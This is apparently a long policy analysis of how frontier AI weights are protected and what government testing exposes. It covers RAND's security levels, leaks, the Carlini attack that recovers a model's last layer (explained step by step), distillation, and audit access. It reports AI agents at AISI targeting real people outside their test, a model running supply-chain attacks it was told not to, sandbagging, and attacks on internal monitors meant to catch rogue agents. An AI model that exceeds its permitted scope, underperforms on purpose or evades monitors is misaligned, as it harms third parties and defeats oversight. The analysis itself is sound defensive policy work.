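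Researchers could do much better than this. Agencies must report major security incidents to Congress, as CISA and the OCC both did, and those reports could supply a fuller count of known thefts. Most agencies also need approval from the White House budget office before they can require companies to file information, and the records of those approvals would help researchers count the stores of company data that agencies hold. Researchers could then sort the stores by how valuable their contents were and how well the agency protected them, for example whether it encrypted the data or kept it offline. They would need the same count for private holders of similar secrets, such as the newswires that Ieremenko broke into, because legislators need to know how much riskier an agency's copy of the weights would be than the developer's.

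A testing centre's own clean record would also be weak evidence that it is secure. Even if no one has stolen anything from the US centre in its three years, a yearly theft risk of 63% would still produce that record about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Ruling out a yearly risk of 2% with the same confidence would take 148 years without a theft.

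## How well developers protect their own weights

As the earlier calculation showed, the risk added by an agency's copy depends on how well the developer guards its own. Developers publish few details of their defences because those details would help attackers, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own statements. Outside experts have put most developers around the second or third of the five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, where they probably could not stop a foreign intelligence service that made a serious effort. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, and the two best-known leaks started with someone who had received a copy from the developer.

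### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money and staff. The first and weakest class is hobbyists. The second is professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once, and the third is criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

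RAND then listed 38 routes to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as a stolen password or outdated software. Others are more exotic, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions or getting a spy hired. With help from the experts it interviewed, RAND scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against a technology company with only basic defences. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for intelligence agencies, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

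A testing agency might add two of the 38 routes. The first is an extra, less secure copy of the data, which RAND warns can undo otherwise comprehensive security, and the second is access that the organisation itself has approved.

The security levels match the classes of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
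|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limits on who can reach sensitive data, login with a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A copy-resistant interface to the weights, constant monitoring, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
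| SL5 | Top states' highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for serving customers, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND included the independent layers because it assumed strong attackers would get past some of the defences. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which stops even a machine's operator from reading data while a program uses it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

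The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, that developing the necessary measures might take five years, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan on a similar timetable. The nonprofit behind it, the SL5 Task Force, includes security staff from several frontier developers and wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with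 up to $1 billion.

The draft would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Physical limits on the speed of the enclave's links would prevent theft even if every other defence failed. At one megabit per second, for example, copying one terabyte would take about 93 days. But the same limits would slow the developer's own work. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, and the draft accepts that this may make such training infeasible.

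Developers can't do all of this by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff checks as the strongest that private companies could feasibly run, and leave open whether these would be enough without the government. They also found that current AI chips have gaps that manufacturers would need years to close. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, has proposed in an article for IFP, a Washington think tank, that the White House lead a two-to-three-year government effort to make SL5 possible, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

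### What developers claim

Anthropic has made some of the most specific claims about its own security. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, ASL-3, as a precaution. Anthropic reported that the new security measures, which include limits on how much data can leave its systems, protect weights against non-state attackers, though the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

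Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-3 should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, as well as state hackers, but only those who use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post. ASL-3 therefore seems to cover slightly less than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders more generally, and much less than SL4.

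The May 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap keeps the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete most of an unpublished list of improvements by July 2027. It also wants comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, which suggests that its records still had gaps.

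The roadmap also expresses doubt that isolated networks are feasible within the next one or two years. The SL5 Task Force's draft, which Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer helped shape, is built around such a network. Both timetables could be right, since the draft aims for 2028 or 2029. But Anthropic expects that its models could automate much of the work of large research teams as early as 2027, so it may have its most valuable models before the defences designed for them are ready.

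Competition makes developers less willing to promise stronger safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that some safeguards were hard for one company to achieve alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some measures, including one of RAND's security levels, now depend on other companies matching them. The policy also has no threshold for offensive hacking, the ability that makes Mythos attractive to steal. The security blog rud.is (2026) noted this in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but found that concerns about hacking had led to changes in the report's appendix on weight security.

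Other developers' frameworks are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that reached its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and stronger security for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework required layered defences and outside audits for highly capable models, but did not tie them to RAND's levels. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promised to apply some of RAND's recommendations only "if and when" its models proved proficient at dangerous tasks. The assessors gave that framework no credit for measurable security thresholds because it had none. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

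These are all the companies' own statements. No outside audit of a frontier developer's weight security seems to be public. Testing the models can't replace an audit, because most of the defences sit behind the interface that testers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes a system of independent audits, warns that looking only at the visible interface can make a company seem much safer than it is. An agency that receives a login under an access law would therefore learn little about how well the developer guards the weights, unless the law also let it inspect the network.

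### What outsiders estimate

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force's draft, gave her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on some SL4 measures. She stressed that no company had said so publicly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) gave a slightly lower rating, stating that no company yet met SL3. Neither source published evidence for its rating, but the two ratings nearly agree.

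Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI risks, was much harsher. Gladstone's April 2025 report called the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", according to Arnold (2025) in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Arnold, a political scientist, says Gladstone had unusual inside access. The report described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for under $20,000, and Chinese-made parts that could let attackers in. It also described a technique for working out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses.

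Most of these examples don't involve stealing weights. Paralysing a data centre is sabotage, and a thief who knows a model's architecture still has to get the weights. Arnold also writes that Chinese intelligence services probably already have access to important secrets, including weights, but this is a judgement about their abilities, not a documented theft. Gladstone had previously urged strict regulation of AI in a report for the State Department, so it was not a neutral observer. Its overall view still fits the other two estimates, since a company between SL2 and SL3 has few defences against a state.

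If the estimates are right, the added risk from an agency's copy depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A leading intelligence service could probably take them from most developers already, so a second copy would give it a choice of targets but might not change the outcome much. Criminals and ordinary insiders have a harder time stealing from a developer near SL3, so an agency copy with SL2 protection would help them a good deal. As developers improve their security, a less protected agency copy will help states in the same way. A copy that adds little risk in 2026 could be the easiest one to steal in 2029 if developers reach SL5 by then and the agency doesn't.

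### Leaks and thefts so far

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who later sponsored the bill to send weights to the Energy Department, wrote to Meta that June to question how it had released the models.

The second leak involved the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it came from his company and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak. A developer could also watermark an agency's copy, which would help trace a theft but wouldn't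 prevent it.

In both cases the weights leaked through someone the developer had shared them with, as opponents of government copies would expect. But two cases are very little evidence. If leaks were equally likely to start with a developer or a recipient, both would start with recipients a quarter of the time. The recipients also weren't much like a testing agency. Meta had sent the files to many researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model fairly openly. An agency with a few vetted testers should do better, though some of the agencies in the previous section did worse.

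As with the agency breaches, the known cases leave out any theft nobody noticed. The people who leaked these two models posted them online, which a spy would not do. RAND notes most state hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security interviewees said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public.

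The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, evidently not counting the two leaks as thefts. No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights seems to have become public in 2026 either. This is mild evidence that criminals haven't stolen such weights, since they would probably sell or publish a stolen model, but it is much weaker evidence that states haven't.

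Thieves have taken things other than weights from AI companies. According to The Cipher Brief, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details about the design of its technology, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that at least two frontier companies have lost research secrets and that there are probably many similar cases nobody knows about. OpenAI's breach became public only when the press reported it more than a year later.

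Research secrets are easier to steal than weights. They are spread across documents, code and people's memories, so a company can't lock them in one place, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* counts 44 ways to steal them. The lack of known weight thefts may be partly because thieves found these secrets easier to take. Testers who work inside a developer's offices could pick them up even without access to the weights.

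### Unauthorised access through suppliers

In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to a restricted Anthropic model without stealing it, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic had limited the model, an early version of Mythos called Mythos Preview, to selected partners. One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model using details about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but had been using it continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

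Anthropic said it was investigating a report that intruders had gained access through a supplier's environment. It had no evidence that they had got beyond that environment or affected its own systems, EM360Tech reports. The company later disclosed that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an access key and used Mythos Preview, but that nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both accounts probably describe the same episode.

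A testing agency's remote access could leak through a tester's account, just as the contractor's access leaked. Anthropic's experience also suggests that keeping a model's location secret is a poor defence, since one supplier's leak helped the intruders exploit another supplier's access. Unlike Meta and Mistral, though, Anthropic could still cut the intruders off.

Suppliers can also bring in far more people than an agency would. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that about 50,000 people had access to platforms where humans give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. Outside suppliers had vetted the workers, and Anthropic said many of those suppliers had poor screening. A few dozen government testers would be a small addition to that group, though their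 safeguards-off version would probably have fewer restrictions.

### How many places already hold the weights

Companies that run AI models often have many copies of each one. To answer users' questions, a model has to be in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold one copy of a one-terabyte model. A developer that served customers with 100,000 of these chips could be running about 12,500 copies of such a model.

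Another copy of the weights in the same data centre would add almost nothing to the risk of theft, because the same defences would protect it. So the number of organisations that control the machines is a better measure of that risk than the number of copies.

By that measure, the weights of a released model already have several holders. Anthropic sells access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has used data centres run by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Both companies' models have also gone onto classified government networks. In 2024, Microsoft set up an isolated version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, and Anthropic's models became available to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Los Alamos National Laboratory received a copy of OpenAI's o3. Nobody publishes a full list, but a testing agency would often be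 something like the fifth or sixth holder, not the second. If it could test on a classified network that already has the model, it might add no holder at all.

Cloud companies are themselves a risk. A critic of Anthropic's policy argues that the company's promise to resist corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build competing models and run machines that process Claude's weights. Anthropic's defenders could reply that cloud employees with that access count as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy doesn't claim to stop. But then the promise doesn't cover some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

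In 2024 RAND advised developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to give fewer people access. It thought most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year, but said frontier companies had not yet fully carried them out. Giving an agency a copy would go against this advice, as does selling a model through three clouds, which developers accept because it brings in customers. A developer that objects to a government copy on security grounds should be able to explain why the agency would guard it worse than the cloud companies that already have one. That should be easier to argue about the small civilian centre than about the NSA.

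The comparison with existing holders works best for models that are already on sale. Under the laws and bills that require testing before release, the agency would get the model before most of the clouds that sell it. At that stage the weights may be only in the data centres where the developer trained the model and uses it internally, though a cloud company may own those too. Some models stay there, such as Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report and has no plans to release. The Senate bill would cover a model like that if its training run were large enough, and an agency copy could then double the number of organisations that hold the weights.

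## What remote testing exposes and what it can measure

Remote testing leaves the weights with the developer, but someone who breaks into the agency can still steal other things, mainly access to a model with its safeguards off. The quality of the tests also affects the risk of weight theft, because an agency that can't learn what it needs through remote tests has a reason to demand a copy of the weights.

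### A remote test, step by step

The developer creates an account for each tester and issues an access key, which works like a long password that the tester's software sends with every request. A thief who copies a key can send requests as if he were the tester. The key doesn't give access to the storage that holds the weights, so to reach them he would need to exploit a flaw in the developer's own software, which he could also look for from a customer's account.

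Next, the developer may supply a version of the model trained without refusals for the test, or turn off the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers can turn off the classifiers themselves because the institute is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* (2026). An intruder who took over an AISI account might therefore be able to use the model with the classifiers off.

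Use of the unfiltered model is probably the most valuable thing a thief could get from remote testing access. With its cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In a week, a thief could make about ten attempts of that length one after another, or more in parallel. He could also use the model to search the developer's own network for a route to the weights. He would risk detection, because his requests would run on the developer's machines, where the developer could read them.

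The testers then send their prompts. In a hacking test, the model writes a command, the testers' software runs it inside a simulated network and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next command. An intruder on the testers' machines could read all of this as it happened.

The testers save the answers, the scores and their own notes, which may include working attack code and prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces such prompts even against the best-defended systems. AISI has also attacked frontier companies' internal monitors to test them. Those results could help a thief who already had an AI agent running inside a company to keep it undetected.

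Finally, the developer closes the accounts when testing ends, so a stolen key stops working and the intruder keeps only the text he has copied. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends 20 business days, which would give an intruder about a month, compared with the 343 days that the second intruder at OPM had.

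### How much a model's outputs reveal

An attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can work out some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the interface customers used.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 scores.

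Suppose an attacker sends *n* random prompts and makes the resulting lists of scores the columns of a matrix **Q**. Then **Q** = **W** × **H**, where **H** contains the model's internal numbers for each prompt. The rank of **Q**, which is the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed *h*. The attacker sends more prompts until the rank stops growing, and the rank at that point is the width. A standard decomposition of **Q** then gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

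No company offered the full list of token scores. But some interfaces, including OpenAI's, returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bonus to push other tokens into the returned group a few at a time, then corrected for its effect. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards.

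The stolen last layer of that LLaMA model has about 131 million weights, slightly less than 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version, the last layer's share is about 0.4%. Researchers had earlier copied much simpler networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues explain that none of those methods worked on production language models.

Deeper remote access exposes more information about a model. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can see gradients, which show how each weight should change during training, might recover a model's parameters "or even weights". For weights, they cite a 2021 attack that, according to Carlini and colleagues, recovered only the final layer of a model whose other layers were public. It doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a whole frontier model this way.

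An ordinary test also produces too little text to contain the weights. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about two bytes. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated network twelve times, at a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, or roughly 880 million tokens in total. Even if a saboteur had rigged OpenAI's servers to encode the weights in every token, the output would hold less than two gigabytes of them, under 0.2% of a one-terabyte model.

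### Copying without the weights

A rival can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which is the distillation that members of Congress complained about. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training material.

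Anthropic made these attributions itself and used them to argue for export controls it already supported. If they are right, this kind of copying happens mainly through ordinary customer accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough to look unremarkable, and the resellers who ran them replaced any that Anthropic banned. A law that requires remote testing doesn't create this problem and would add very few accounts.

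Even so, a tester's account, unlike a customer's, would offer a copier early access to new models and answers to questions that the public version refuses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so copiers evidently care about having the latest model. Someone who wanted an imitation with strong hacking skills would learn more from the otherwise refused answers than from those the public version gives.

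Someone copying a model might also be hard to spot among genuine testers. Anthropic looks for heavy, repetitive traffic concentrated on a narrow ability, but a tester running the same challenge a hundred times would produce similar traffic. Volume alone wouldn't reveal the copying either. If DeepSeek's exchanges had averaged 1,000 tokens each, a figure assumed here for illustration, its whole campaign would have used about a sixth as many tokens as AISI's twelve runs.

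Stolen answers lose their value fairly quickly. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A thief who used or imitated an unreleased model would gain a lead of months, unless the open models fall further behind.

### What official testers measured in 2026

Some of the most detailed official reports on remote-style tests come from AISI. Every measurement in them requires only sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs, so the weights never had to leave the developer.

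AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in two of ten attempts.

By December that simulation had become too easy for the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a harder one called Zero Energy, a company network designed with professional security advice and no deliberate way in. The models had no logins and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in its place. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards and kept the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in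 all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve this simulation.

AISI's test on a simulated network is weaker evidence about real companies. The network had no human defenders and lacked recent software updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router also let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. A copy of the weights would not have fixed any of these problems with the simulated network.

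In a test published in September, AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off, and watched whether it attacked software outside the agreed scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may be incomplete. Examining the model's internal calculations might help, but a login for ordinary use doesn't allow that.

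Testers also need plenty of computing time. AISI has found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes how capable it appears. A developer that sets a low limit for security reasons could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

### Whether outputs are enough

When a model breaks into a network during a test, the testers know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capabilities. If the model fails, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or they prompted it the wrong way.

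*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss faults. A model can receive so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Testers with access to the internals can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant ability appears.

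Later work supports part of this argument. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Methods that relied only on a model's outputs failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one, but a small amount of extra training reliably revealed the hidden ability.

Token probabilities also help testers detect rare answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. Testers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, but if the interface shows that word's probability, they can read the probability from a single reply. However, Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of information to recover the last layer.

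One reply to Casper and colleagues is that black-box access has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Testers examine the system's actual behaviour, can easily repeat a query, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when testers need deeper access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying over the EU AI Act, claiming there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

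The disagreement matters less for weight theft than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. They describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process on a model through an interface but can't copy its weights. In their comparison, this allows every technique for attacking, interpreting or retraining the model that a full copy would allow. Some developers already offer customers a limited version. For example, customers could retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud without receiving the weights.

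Charnock and colleagues (2026) sorted the access options into three levels because existing rules were vague. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access, and a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, calls for "sufficient technical access".

| Level | What testers get | When it might suit | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, sometimes without safeguards, and basic information about the model | Minor updates and low-risk models | Use of the model, its answers |
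| AL2 | Also token probabilities, some internal signals, retraining on the testers' data, and more documents | Releases with a significant jump in ability | The model's width and other design details, ways around its safeguards |
| AL3 | Full view of internal signals and gradients, custom retraining, and comprehensive documents | Step changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the tests | Possibly some parameters, and research secrets in the documents |

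The documents may be a bigger risk than the interface, since research secrets are easier to steal than weights. At the highest level of access, testers could see how the developer chose its training data and what its internal tests found, and they would probably keep notes.

Testing at AL1 with safeguards off reveals a good deal about the abilities that most access laws target, such as hacking and help with weapons. It is less convincing for judging whether a model hides its abilities or behaves well only because it recognises a test. An agency that has to judge this has a reasonable claim to AL2 or AL3, either through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers or by working on the developer's premises.

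Short testing periods may limit evaluators as much as restricted access does. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators received one week with two Claude models, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Giving them a month would keep their accounts open longer, but the extra weeks would still expose only temporary use of the model.

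### Protections and the risks they reduce

Testers' environments failed in 2026. In the most serious case, in July, AI agents under test at AISI used their internet access to target real people and organisations for about three days before the institute's monitoring raised an alarm. Developers should therefore assume that someone may break into a tester's systems, and set up testers' accounts so that an intruder would gain as little as possible.

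| Protection | Risk it mainly reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A named account for each tester, with a second proof of identity | Shared or stolen passwords | Doesn't stop an intruder who controls the tester's computer |
| Access only from a secure room or approved machines | Use of a stolen key from elsewhere | Slows testers down |
| Limits on the number of requests | Bulk copying of answers | Can make a model look weaker |
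| Token probabilities only for tests that need them | Recovery of the last layer | Rare behaviour is harder to measure |
| Keys that expire | Long-term use of a stolen key | Testers have to renew them |
| Logs kept by both sides | Misuse that nobody notices | The logs are worth stealing too |
| Encrypted records with a deletion date | Theft of old test results | Others may be unable to check the results later |

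Credentials that expire quickly are easy to set up and directly address the worst loss in a remote test. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026 for tests with reduced safeguards, recommends practising emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A key that lasted one day would have hindered the outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, because they would have needed a new key every day.

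Request limits give only modest protection. They would slow someone trying to copy a model from millions of its answers, but testers need large allowances too. The limits do little against the attack on the last layer, since Carlini and colleagues needed only slightly more than 2,048 full lists of scores to find the width of one small model. Withholding token probabilities and the option to boost chosen tokens is more effective.

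Logs are most useful when the developer and the agency compare them. If the developer's log contains requests missing from the agency's, someone is probably using a stolen key from another machine. Requests an intruder sent from the tester's own computer would appear in both logs, so the agency also has to ask its staff whether they sent them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has added monitoring that follows tests as they run. It resumed most of its testing that autumn.

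An intelligence agency may not want the developer to see its prompts, because questions about weapons or foreign networks can reveal classified information. Without logs, the developer loses its best chance of noticing a thief. As a compromise, the developer could record the time, source and size of each request but not its text, while the agency stores the full record and opens it to a cleared investigator after a suspected breach. The developer could still notice a key being used at three in the morning or from the wrong network, but it would have to rely on the agency to find misuse during normal working hours.

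## On-site testing, protected hardware and copies held by government

Some tests need more than a remote connection, because the testers want to examine a model's internals or because their questions are secret. The testers can work on the developer's premises, run the test on hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, or install a copy of the model in a government facility.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | What a dishonest or hacked tester could take | What it can test | Cost and delay |
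|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | The developer | Research secrets, and the weights if internal barriers are weak | Nearly everything except classified questions | Skilled staff, and weeks of negotiation over terms |
| Protected hardware | The host, who should not be able to read the data | The agreed results, or much more if he can open the machine | Mainly fixed sets of questions | Special chips and software that both sides must inspect; only small trials so far |
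| Copy in a government facility | The agency | The weights | Everything, including classified questions | Servers, a secure building and cleared staff; often months |

### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

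In October, Anthropic gave an initial six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's French article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Withholding the architecture also makes stolen weights harder to use.

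Neither article mentions the weight files. If Anthropic's risk teams can use the models but can't copy the files, the METR team presumably can't copy them either. Six more people with that access would add little to the risk of theft at a company with thousands of employees.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these evaluators will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. He argues that this falls well short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff.

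These limits make theft somewhat less likely, but they also make it easier for the company to hide problems. The terms for checkpoints matter more to the risk of theft. METR will sample from the checkpoints, meaning it will run them and read their answers, which it can do without holding the files. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will use its own software platform. If that platform ran on Goodfire's servers, internal data about OpenAI's models would leave OpenAI's systems.

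The companies seem to worry most about evaluators taking research secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might notice an evaluator photographing a screen but can't stop the evaluator from remembering what they read, and employees may be less frank when an observer is present.

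Attackers have already targeted evaluators. In August METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Since the team uses Anthropic's hardware, an intruder in METR's own network should find little of that work there.

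Evaluators can also make a developer harder to steal from. Earlier in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Those systems are mainly meant to detect misbehaving AI agents, so fixing them would do less to stop a human thief, but an agent that evaded its monitors could also copy weights.

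On-site testing requires money and scarce experts. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times the annual budget of the US government's civilian testing centre. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, which raises doubts about Accenture's independence. Government officials doing the same work would not depend on the developer's money. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, who kept their access after the OCC breach.

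### Source-code inspection centres

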